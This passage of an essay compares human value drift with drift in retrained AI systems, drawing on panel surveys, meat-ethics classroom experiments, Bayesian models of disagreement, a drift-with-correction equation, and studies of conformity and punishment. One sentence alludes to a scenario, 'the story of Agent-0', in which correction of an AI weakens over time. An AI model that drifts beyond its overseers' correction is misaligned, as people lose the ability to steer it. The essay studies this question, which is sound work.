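| Samples reviewed by Bardi and colleagues | one month | about 0.90 | 32% |
| Samples reviewed by Bardi and colleagues | two years | about 0.60 | 63% |
| Young adults | first four years | 0.69 | 56% |
| Young adults | next four years | 0.77 | 48% |
| Teenagers | three years | 0.30 to 0.56 | 84% to 66% |

After two years, people's answers are 63% as far from their own earlier answers as from a stranger's. Some of this distance is noise, since answers also differ after one month, when few people's values have changed much. Treating the whole one-month distance as noise lowers the two-year figure only to about 58%.

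This looks like far more change than Kiley and Vaisey found, partly because a correlation between two interviews reflects every change present at the second, including changes that reverse by the third. The value questionnaires also detect small shifts in emphasis that a yes-or-no question about abortion misses. The distances are useful for comparing people with AI systems because the same calculation works for any learner that can fill in the questionnaire twice. The calculation would also need a distance between strangers, which could come from a group of AI systems that differ from one another or from a human group.

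Bardi and colleagues found that people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and that age made only a marginal difference after accounting for those events. They also describe research showing that some events change values only temporarily. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people gave more importance to security for a time and then returned to the earlier level.

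### Countries moving apart

A population's values can change even if few adults change theirs, because each generation may start with different values. A comparison between human value drift and drift across a line of retrained AI models should therefore cover generations as well as individuals.

The longest worldwide record is the World Values Survey, which has interviewed a new sample of adults in each participating country at intervals since 1981. Researchers compared answers to 40 questions, given up to 2022 by about 406,000 people in 76 countries that took part more than once. For each question, they averaged the answers within each country and measured how widely the averages varied between countries. This variation grew over time on 27 of the 40 questions.

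National opinions diverged most on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group. The spread of national opinion grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience. Opinions generally did not diverge any faster on questions that set religious values against secular ones.

Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% between their first survey and their last, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Other countries moved the same way at different speeds. Between 2000 and the early 2020s, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Much of the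 worldwide divergence arose this way, as rich Western countries became more permissive while many Asian and African countries changed little.

Countries near each other have become more alike in their values, even as regions have moved apart. Among 33 countries surveyed in all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not clearly change from the 2000s to the 2010s. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

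*World Value Drift*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes these results as value drift. The term fits countries, but the survey can't show whether any individual drifted, because it doesn't follow the same people over time. The results also don't suggest that Pakistanis and Australians learn by different rules, since different experiences and starting values could account for all of the divergence. The two peoples have lived under different governments, with different religions, schools and newspapers. Even Canada and Hong Kong, whose incomes per person both roughly doubled from about $25,000 after 2000, had little else in common over those years.

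### One argument about meat

Teachers sometimes give many people the same argument in the same week. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes an experiment that did this with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute video. The researchers could randomise the groups only roughly.

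About a week later, in an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Before the discussions, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups.

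Cokelet and Singer had predicted a drop, but Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable effect, since philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors yet report eating about as much of it. The drop came from many students buying slightly less meat, rather than from many becoming vegetarian. When the researchers read through the receipts of the students who bought the least meat, they found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat before the class.

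Students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly, with a correlation of −0.13 between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat. When the researchers gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, 10% of each group chose a meal without meat. The students who read about charity were slightly less inclined to give up luxuries than those who read about meat. This may be the backlash that Coppock did not find in his persuasion experiments, or the charity students may have better understood how much they would have to give up.

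It is uncertain how long such effects last. The Riverside receipts showed no fading over the several weeks they covered. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a similar experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante at Occidental College, where students heard about the climate and health effects of meat. Meat fell from about 58% to about 54% of their purchases but was back near its old level by the end of the academic year. However, in a dataset of more than 100,000 meals, students who received information about meat and climate change reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over three years. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments in which a 20-minute film changed what people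 intended to eat but had no measurable effect on what they ate.

None of these experiments isolates a change in values, because the students also learned facts about factory farms or the climate, and those facts could change what they buy without changing what they care about. The teaching also included more than argument, since all the instructors for the meat groups in the first Riverside experiment were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

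### What a study of update rules would need

Panels and world surveys can't show whether people who have the same experience change differently, because researchers don't control what happens to participants between interviews. The link between life events and value change suggests that experiences matter a great deal, but people who revise their values easily may also be more likely to emigrate, divorce or change careers.

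The second Riverside experiment comes closer. This time, every student in three classes read the Rachels article, and half also saw the film. Before and after, 518 students answered the same questions. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average answer rose by 0.63 points. The published statistics imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, more than twice the average change. Some students must have changed their answers much more than others, and some probably moved away from Rachels's conclusion.

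Much of that spread may be noise rather than variety in people's update rules. A student who hesitates between two answers may tick one in September and the other in November without having learned anything. The questionnaires also asked about casual sex, luxury spending and illegal music downloads, which the discussions of meat did not cover, so changes in those answers would give a rough estimate of the noise.

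The students' experiences also differed somewhat. After the discussions, the researchers invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One instructor reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

A better study would give all participants the same material to study alone, except for a control group who would study something unrelated. It would measure people's values several times beforehand, to establish their starting points and how much their answers normally vary. It would also test what facts they had learned, so that researchers could compare people who now believed the same things about pigs. Follow-up interviews over several years would show which changes lasted.

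Above all, it would need more than one lesson. A person's change after a lesson can be written as

*change = average effect of the lesson × (1 + personal tendency) + noise*

where the personal tendency is positive for people who usually move further than average and negative for those who move less. After a single lesson, nobody can separate the tendency from the noise. After two lessons on unrelated subjects, a stable tendency would make the same people move further both times, which is how Buser and colleagues showed that conservatism carries over from one test to another.

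The study would also have to be large. Suppose that lessons are about as effective as the one on meat, that answers are about as noisy, and that people's responsiveness varies with a standard deviation of half the average effect. The correlation between how much people change after one lesson and how much they change after another would then be only about 0.045. The study would need nearly 4,000 participants to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Asking several questions on each subject and averaging the answers would reduce the noise, so fewer participants would be needed.

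## When different update rules drive two learners apart

No study has followed people with known update rules for twenty years, so nobody has observed whether small differences in how people learn grow or fade. We can calculate the answer for very simple learners.

The two urns from the Danish experiment can be called Black, which holds 70% black balls, and Red, which holds 70% red balls. An experimenter secretly picks one and draws balls from it, putting each one back, while observers who start at even odds try to work out which urn it is. As before, a black ball multiplies the odds on Black by 7/3 and a red ball divides them by 7/3. An observer's belief can then be tracked as a running score, the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), which is 0 at even odds, rises by 0.85 with each black ball and falls by 0.85 with each red ball.

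Suppose the urn is Black. As before, Ana follows Bayes's rule exactly and Ben responds half as strongly, so each ball moves his score by only 0.42. A third observer, Cleo, is convinced that someone put the labels on the wrong urns, so she counts every black ball as evidence for Red. The table shows how confident each observer is that the urn is Black.

| Balls drawn | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
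| 4 black, 2 red | 84% | 70% | 16% |
| 21 black, 9 red | 99.996% | 99.4% | 0.004% |

Ana and Ben are never more than about 15 percentage points apart, and both become nearly certain of the truth, though Ben needs twice as many balls to get there. Cleo becomes nearly certain of the opposite, and further draws make her surer. Differences in how strongly people respond to the evidence fade here, but differences in how they interpret it can last.

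A less complete misreading than Cleo's can still do lasting damage. Suppose the urn is Red, and an observer who hopes for Black counts black balls in full but red balls at half weight. In a typical ten draws, the three black balls count as three and the seven red ones as three and a half, so the observer still moves towards the truth, but at an eighth of Ana's speed. At 40% weight, the red balls count as only 2.8, and the observer eventually becomes certain of the wrong urn. The threshold is a weight of 3/7, or about 43%. Two people with weights just above and just below it could follow nearly identical rules and end up certain of opposite things.

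Forgetting, by contrast, keeps an observer from ever becoming permanently certain. If she loses a tenth of her score before each new ball, her score in the Black case averages about 3.4, which corresponds to 97%, however long she watches. Four red balls in a row would take her from there to below even odds, so her disagreements with Ana keep returning.

### When shared evidence brings beliefs together

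Ana and Ben start with the same belief and learn differently. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem on merging, in which people's beliefs come together as they see more of the same evidence. It covers the reverse of Ana and Ben's case, since people start with different beliefs and all learn by Bayes's rule. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the theorem applies to two people who watch the same endless stream of observations, if neither rules out anything the other considers possible. Each can then be certain that their probabilities for everything still to come will converge. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the result as agreement among agents who are rational "and not too opinionated".

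QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. Their views of the whole future are further apart. The largest disagreement they have about any future event, including events that depend on many flips, has fallen from 99 points to 23. (Strictly, a related theorem guarantees merging for a coin with one fixed bias.)

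Two people's beliefs fail to merge if each rules out what the other believes. If one is certain that a coin is exactly fair and the other is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, their predictions for the next flip will always differ by ten percentage points, because each can attribute any run of results to luck.

The theorem's conclusion is about observations, and people can agree on those while disagreeing about what produces them. After 30 draws, Ana thinks the urn is Black and expects 70% of future balls to be black. Cleo thinks the urn is Red, but she expects the same 70% because she also thinks the labels are on the wrong urns. Drawing more balls could not settle their dispute, so someone would have to check the labels.

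### Small doubts about what evidence means

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that tiny doubts about what the evidence means can be enough to cause lasting disagreement, even among people whose convictions are less extreme than Cleo's about the labels.

Here is one of their examples, put in terms of urns. Dora and Emil both follow Bayes's rule, but Dora starts by giving Black a probability of one third and Emil starts by giving it two thirds. Dora expects the main colour in either urn to make up 70% of the draws in the long run, and Emil expects 71%, both give or take a quarter of a percentage point. Each also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the draws have nothing to do with the urn, in which case the share of black balls drawn could be anything.

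Suppose that after an enormous number of draws, 70% of the balls are black. Dora expected this share from Black, so she becomes nearly certain of Black. Emil expected either 71% or 29%. A share of 70% is so unlikely on both hypotheses that he decides the draws were uninformative and goes back to two thirds. If the share had been 71%, Emil would have become certain and Dora would have gone back to one third. Whatever the long-run share is, they end up at least about a third apart.

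Before the first draw, each learner is almost sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that something similar can happen near every standard model of learning, meaning one in which people know exactly how informative each signal is. No matter how little doubt about this is allowed, some form of it leaves a substantial disagreement.

Not every small doubt has this effect. In one family of cases, the outcome depends on how quickly people's probabilities fall as the long-run share moves away from what they expected. If they fall very quickly, as in a bell curve, Emil finds a share of 70% somewhat odd for Black but far odder for Red, and he comes to agree with Dora. If they fall slowly, so that large surprises are never extremely improbable, he remains unsure.

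Refusing to doubt the evidence would be a poor way to keep two learners from drifting apart. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president who has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers there impresses her, and one with five impresses her more. But if a candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. People who can learn that a source is worse than advertised can also disagree about when to start doubting it.

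Disagreement of this kind can take a long time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the doubts are small enough, two people's beliefs first converge, stay close for an arbitrarily long time, and only then separate. After 1,000 draws, chance alone can easily shift the share of black balls by a percentage point, so Emil would need tens of thousands of draws before he had reason to think anything was wrong. A long record of agreement is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If Ana's AI has agreed with her through ten years of shared reading, the two may interpret evidence the same way, or they may differ slightly in ways their reading has not yet tested.

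The case of Dora and Emil also complicates the idea of an update rule. Formally, they use the same rule and differ only in their starting beliefs about urns and draws, but they would seem to follow different rules to someone watching how they respond to the balls.

### When disagreement becomes entrenched

People learn from one another's choices as well as from their own evidence, and this changes which differences matter. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, study a long line of people who try to work out which of two states the world is in. Each person gets a private signal, sees all the earlier choices, and then chooses. Different people may misread the signals or misunderstand how the others think in different ways. But they all agree on which of any two signals is stronger evidence for a given state, so nobody reads the evidence backwards as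 Cleo does.

Entrenched disagreement, in which people with different ways of thinking become certain of different states, can still occur, but only if the split between the groups is stable. A split is stable if, once each group is nearly certain of its own answer, the choices it later sees strengthen that certainty on average. This happens when each group's answer predicts what the group actually sees better than the rival answer does, judged by the group's own understanding of how the world works. If no split is stable, the probability of lasting disagreement is zero.

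Stability alone may not produce entrenched disagreement, because people who start with the same belief may never get far enough apart. Bohren and Hauser add a condition under which some run of choices can separate them. For instance, one group may read both extreme choices as more favorable to a state than the other group does. When both conditions hold, entrenched disagreement has a positive probability from any starting point, though it may not be certain.

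Their main example has people who reason to different depths. Level-1 people follow their own signal and ignore the crowd. Level-2 people assume that everyone else is level-1, so they count each earlier choice as fresh evidence even though many of those choices were partly copied. Level-3 people assume that almost everyone else is level-2, so they go against popular choices to correct for the copying. Depending on the mix of types, the level-2 and level-3 people either become certain of opposite answers or keep changing their minds. If most people are level-1, the level-2 people become certain of the true answer and the level-3 people become certain of the false one.

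Even differences in how strongly people react to signals can matter when they learn from each other. Someone who overreacts to every signal by the same factor still learns the truth from signals alone, as does Ben, who underreacts. But when a crowd is nearly certain, people choose the extreme option on the popular side after a wide range of signals, and the opposite extreme only after a very strong one. Overreaction exaggerates these rare dissenting choices more than the common ones. If people overreact enough, and enough of them learn from the crowd, their beliefs keep swinging back and forth.

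Bohren and Hauser's results also offer some support for the hope that a nearly human AI would stay close to us. If everyone's understanding of the signals and of other people is close enough to correct, everyone learns the truth. Small changes to a rule usually leave the final outcome the same, except near boundaries like the 3/7 weight on red balls. The guarantee of learning the truth covers a question with two possible answers. But Bohren and Hauser report that Frick, Iijima and Ishii found a case where nearly correct ideas can still make people certain of something false. In that case, there are infinitely many possible states, and people see others' choices only privately.

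One learner's bias can also mislead another who has none. In one of Bohren and Hauser's examples, some people read every signal as more favourable to a preferred answer than it is, while others read signals correctly but don't realise that anyone is biased. If half of the people are biased and the bias is severe, neither group ever settles on the truth. If only a fifth are biased, everyone settles on the truth, however severe the bias. An AI that learns from human choices, alongside people who learn from its answers, could be in a similar position.

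### Linked beliefs

People who see the same evidence can also change their beliefs in opposite directions without anyone making a mistake. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) analyses cases in which the meaning of evidence depends on a second belief.

Suppose Ana and Ben are wondering whether the pigs on a certain farm are suffering. An inspector reports that they aren't. Ana and Ben agree that an honest inspector would write such a report for 10% of the farms where pigs suffer and 90% of those where they don't. They also agree that a dishonest inspector would write one for 90% of the farms where pigs suffer, because those farms pay for it, and 50% of the others. But Ana is 90% sure this inspector is honest, and Ben is 90% sure he isn't.

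Before the report, Ana puts the chance that the pigs are suffering at 40%, and Ben puts it at 60%. Afterwards, Ana updates by Bayes's rule to 12% and Ben to 69%. Even if they had both started at 50%, the report would have moved her to 17% and him to 60%, because they disagreed about inspectors, though the subject had never come up.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), found in simulations that such cases were "relatively common" among the models it considered. The simulations don't show how common they are in life, and Coppock's experiments found no backlash between large groups. *Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, offers the Senate hearing of September 2018 as a real example. The Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified, as did Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused him of sexual assault. In a poll before the hearing,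 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days afterwards only 22% were unsure, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Linked beliefs about each witness's reliability could produce this split, but so could several days of listening to party leaders.

Freeborn and colleagues also give a simple formula for how much a background disagreement makes people disagree about a claim. Suppose people would think a claim 60 percentage points more likely if its source were reliable than if it weren't. Two people who still differ by 50 points about whether the source is reliable after seeing the evidence will then differ by 60% of 50, or 30 points, about the claim. In this simpler model, background disagreement leaves a gap between people but doesn't move them in opposite directions. Freeborn and colleagues include people's standards of evaluation among the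 background beliefs that can have this effect, so a difference in values could lead to a disagreement about facts.

These explanations have a limit, because a Bayesian can't predict which way her own opinion will move. When Ana is 70% sure of Black, she gives the next ball a 58% chance of being black, which would take her to 84%, and a 42% chance of being red, which would take her back to 50%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 70%, her current confidence. Yet people often can predict the direction. For example, someone moving to a very liberal city may expect to become more liberal there. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that standard rational models fail to account for this predictable polarisation. *Rational Polarization* argues that it can be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions. An outsider who knows which urn it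 is can predict where Ana is heading, but a learner that can predict its own drift isn't doing ordinary Bayesian learning.

### Questions without an agreed answer

The urn is either Black or Red, and its type affects which balls come out. Values may not be like this. Suppose Ana and the AI disagree about how much a pig's suffering should count compared with a child's. Moral realists think such questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone believes, and anti-realists deny this.

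If the realists are right, two learners might converge on the truth, but they would have to agree on what counts as evidence for it. Much of the evidence philosophers use consists of intuitions about particular cases, and they disagree about how far to trust those intuitions. Ana might take her strong feeling that her own child comes first as evidence that her child does come first, while the AI might take it as evidence of how evolution shaped parents. Ana and the AI could agree on every prediction of what people will feel and do, as Ana and Cleo agree about the balls, without coming any closer to agreeing on what matters.

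If the anti-realists are right, there is no hidden state for the evidence to reveal, so the merging theorems don't apply to values. They would still apply to the factual questions that moral opinions depend on, such as whether fish feel pain.

Differences in how strongly two learners update may also persist when they are learning values. After 30 balls, Ana's score was 10.2 and Ben's was 5.1, and the gap was still growing. Their beliefs came together only because a probability can't go above 100%, but there is no obvious limit to how much someone can care about pigs. If a hundred books each moved Ana by one unit and Ben by half a unit in the same direction, they would end up 50 units apart.

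Real values probably don't grow like this without limit. Most of the changes that Kiley and Vaisey found in Americans' attitudes were temporary, which suggests that something pulls people back towards their earlier attitudes. Whether a gap keeps growing depends on how strong this pull is compared with the drift.

### Drift with correction

The following equation is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any measurement:

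*next gap = (1 − k) × gap + d*

Here *d* is the distance that drift adds at each step, and *k* is the share of the existing gap that correction removes. The correction could be a colleague's objection, retraining by an engineer, or a person's return to old habits. The forgetful observer's score follows the same equation, with forgetting in place of correction.

Suppose drift adds 1 unit to the gap per step and correction removes 10% of the gap. Starting from zero, the gap goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. Its growth slows because correction removes more as the gap gets larger. The gap settles at 10, where correction removes the 1 unit that drift adds. In general, it settles at *d* divided by *k*, where *d* is the drift per step and *k* is the fraction of the gap that correction removes.

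If correction is just as strong but comes only once every 100 steps, drift adds 100 units between corrections. The gap then builds up to 1,000 just before each correction, which reduces it to 900. Stronger correction helps but can't fully make up for the delay, because even if every correction removed the whole gap, 100 units would build up before the next one. With no correction, *k* is 0 and the gap grows by 1 unit per step without limit.

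A learner that drifts a hundred times faster than a person doesn't have to end up with a larger gap if correction speeds up as much as drift does. In the example, the gap grows from 10 to 1,000 only because 100 steps of drift happen between corrections instead of one. How quickly people actually correct AI systems has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the equation.

The equation also optimistically assumes that the gap is a single number somebody can see, that correction always narrows it, and that correction removes the same share of the gap whatever its size. If correctors could remove no more than half a unit per step, the gap would grow by half a unit per step forever. The gap could also keep growing if correction weakened over time, as it does in the story of Agent-0.

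The most important assumption is that drift always goes in the same direction. If a coin toss instead decided the direction of each 1-unit step, the steps would partly cancel out. The table compares the two kinds of drift, using the root-mean-square, a standard measure of typical size, for random drift.

| Correction | Gap with steady drift | Typical gap with random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at every step | 10 | 2.3 |
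| 10% every 100 steps, just before correction | 1,000 | 23 |
| None, after 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 100 |

Without correction, random drift has no limit, but the typical gap grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A slight lean in one direction eventually outweighs the randomness. If each random step were about 1 unit and the lean averaged 0.1 units per step, each would move the learner about 10 units after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the lean would move the learner 1,000 units and the randomness about 100.

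## Approval, imitation and punishment among people

Much of the correction that keeps people's values close together comes from the people they spend time with. If Ben starts to neglect difficult patients, Ana may look disappointed, the other nurses will keep treating those patients well in front of him, and someone may eventually refuse to swap shifts with him. He may respond because he wants to be liked, because he tends to do what everyone else does, or because neglecting patients has started to have bad consequences for him.

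### How approval could shape what people want

Byrnes theorizes that people want to be liked because of what he calls Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes it as part of the brain's innate reward system, which also makes pain feel bad and food feel good to a hungry person.

Suppose Ana admits to a patient that she gave him the wrong dose. Zoe, a senior nurse Ana admires, sees this and is visibly pleased. Because the two are paying attention to each other, Zoe's pleasure triggers a reward signal in Ana's brain, and Ana becomes more inclined to admit mistakes in future. If Zoe had winced, the signal would have been negative. The next time Ana makes a mistake, she is alone, but she imagines what Zoe would think of her for admitting it and gets a fainter version of the same reward. Byrnes guesses that people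 do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that the feeling it produces is what we call pride. Ana also gains if Zoe associates her with honesty, and criticising a dishonest colleague strengthens that association, so Ana becomes more willing to punish people who lie.

The part of the theory most relevant to value drift is about which desires people regard as their own. Byrnes gives the example of liking both reading in bed and walking alone. Someone whose friends admire walkers and look down on readers will probably think of walking as what he really wants and reading as a weakness. With different friends, he would think the opposite. If this is right, approval can change people's values as well as their conduct. Byrnes contrasts approval with secretly rewarding a robot whenever its owner notices it following a rule, which he thinks would only make the robot want to be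 noticed.

All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes places the circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the groups of neurons it would need. He is still revising his ideas. In June 2026, he added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading and recommending his work on Approval Reward instead.

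One reader pointed out that approval might keep punishment going but couldn't have started it. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and the first punisher would have had no such onlookers. Byrnes replied that punishment could start with ordinary conflicts. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice gets angry. After seeing many such quarrels, people learn that anger at something is a sign of thinking it bad. Anger at liars can then impress people who value honesty. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out in detail how a conflict makes the brain treat someone as an enemy.

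Better evidence supports the weaker claim that disapproval alone can change what people do. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, cite research in which people who gave little to a group gave more after others signalled disapproval without fining them. Approval Reward would explain this, but so would a selfish interest in staying on good terms with people whose help one may need.

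Even if Byrnes is right, approval makes people more like whomever they happen to admire. He notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore the norms of 40-year-olds, and that they could pick up honesty or ruthlessness this way. People can also escape disapproval without changing, by avoiding the subject, deciding that the critic doesn't matter, or finding new friends. Some people may hardly feel disapproval. Byrnes suggests that certain sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, which would weaken their response to other people's reactions but leave drives such as hunger at normal strength.

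### Doing what most people do

A new nurse on Ana's ward has to learn how things are done there, and the easiest way is to copy. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson have studied conformist transmission, a kind of copying in which people are disproportionately likely to adopt whatever is most common. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) links it to the striking differences in beliefs and values that can exist between genetically similar people in similar environments.

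A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose 60% of the nurses on a ward report one another's mistakes and the rest keep quiet. If each newcomer copied one nurse at random, about 60% of newcomers would report mistakes too. If each newcomer instead watched three nurses chosen at random and did what at least two of them did, about 65% would. If each later generation learned from the previous one in the same way, the share would rise to 72%, 80%, 90% and then 97%. On a ward where 40% report mistakes at first, the share would fall to 3% after five generations.

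Conformist copying therefore makes members of a group more alike but can widen the differences between groups. It may partly explain why, in the World Values Survey, neighbouring countries became more similar while regions moved apart, although shared experiences could also explain that.

Copying the majority can also keep a harmful norm in place. If a tenth of the nurses on the second ward began reporting mistakes again, fewer than 3% of the next newcomers would follow them, even if reporting would save lives. Real newcomers also notice results and listen to reasons, so a clearly better practice can still spread.

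The best-known evidence that people follow a majority comes from experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s. Participants had to say which of three lines was as long as another line. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and in some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud, with the participant speaking second to last. Participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of those trials.

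Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with about 200 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. They also cite a review of 44 close replications, mostly with male students in the United States, in which the error rate averaged 25%. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a successful Bosnian replication with a rate of 35.4%. So the effect is well established, although most answers were correct.

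Some of the students in Bern earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. This suggests that some of the others knew the right answer but went along with the group because they lost no money by doing so. A franc is small compared with the 20 francs everyone received for taking part, so a larger reward might have lowered the error rate further.

The students then answered five political questions, again after hearing most of the group answer. When the others said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% who favored more power when the others said the unions shouldn't have it. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. This compares pressure in opposite directions, so the shift from what students would have said on their own was presumably smaller. The questions were also fairly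 mild, and many students may not have thought much about them.

An early study by Richard Crutchfield had only 90 participants, but it did include people who answered alone. Of these, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people under group pressure. Answers were anonymous, so participants had little reason to fear disapproval. They may have treated the majority's opinion as evidence. That explanation is less convincing for Asch's experiments, in which people compared lines they could see for themselves.

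If people conform mainly to win approval, those who want it most should conform most. Franzen and Mader measured the desire for approval with a questionnaire and found no clear link to conformity overall, and only a small one among women. This is some evidence against a large role for approval. But the questionnaire may have measured the desire badly, and it could miss a drive that nearly everyone has to about the same degree. The other people in the room were strangers, whose approval should matter less on Byrnes's account than that of friends or idols.

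### Paying to punish

Someone who doesn't care what others think may still care about losing money. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, studied the effect of fines in a game with 112 students. In each round, students in anonymous groups of four received 20 tokens each, worth real money. They could keep their tokens or contribute some to a shared project. The project paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, so a contributed token earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the contributor.

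If everyone contributed everything, each student ended the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But a student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything ended with 44, and the others got 24 each.

In half of the rounds, students then saw what each member of their group had contributed and could pay to punish one another. Each punishment point reduced the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. If three full contributors each gave the free rider two points, he would drop from 44 tokens to 17.6, while each of them would drop from 24 to 22. He would then have done better to contribute. But nobody who cared only about money would spend 2 tokens to punish a stranger they didn't expect to meet again. If everyone was selfish in this way and knew that the others were too, nobody should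 have punished or contributed.

The students behaved quite differently. The table shows their average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All rounds, without punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, without punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

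In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of students contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. The results were similar in extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice.

Students mainly punished people who contributed less than the rest of the group, and they punished larger shortfalls more heavily. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. Students who were punished after keeping some of their tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

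Punishment even raised contributions from people who gave little without it. Fehr and Gächter counted students as free riders if they contributed nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment. When punishment was possible, these students gave an average of 10 to 12 tokens more per round.

Groups earned about 40% less in the first round with punishment than in the first round without it. By the last round, they earned about 20% more with punishment than without it if their members stayed the same, and 10% more if their members changed every round.

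Fehr and Gächter think people pay to punish because they are angry. They asked 33 other students to imagine giving 16 tokens in a group where one member gave only 2, and then running into that person. Their median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they imagined being the one who gave 2, they expected the others' anger to be higher, with a median of 7. Anger doesn't require an audience. The students in the game were anonymous, so Approval Reward could explain their punishing only if they imagined being observed.

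### Punishing the generous

Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token a student spent on punishment took three from the target. When students could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29% of their tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative.

How heavily students punished people who gave less than they did varied relatively little between cities. The larger differences were in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing people who gave at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished generous people as heavily as free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, and in some of them the opportunity to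 punish did nothing to increase cooperation. (The participants were all undergraduates, so they may not be typical of their cities.)

Revenge seems to partly explain antisocial punishment. Students didn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the more generous members. Across all the cities, students who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, though the effect was strong in only seven individual cities. In cities with more antisocial punishment, people who gave little also responded less to being punished. They had less reason to give more if others might punish them for that too, and they may have been less ashamed of giving little.

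The earlier equation for drift with correction assumed that correction always narrows the gap between two agents. If Ana joined a group that punished generosity, correction could widen the gap between her and Ben. Henrich argues that punishment and reputation can keep almost any behaviour stable, from cooperation to spite. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to punish benefits only societies with strong norms of cooperation. They also found more antisocial punishment in countries where such norms, or the rule of law, were weak.

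### When the whole group moves

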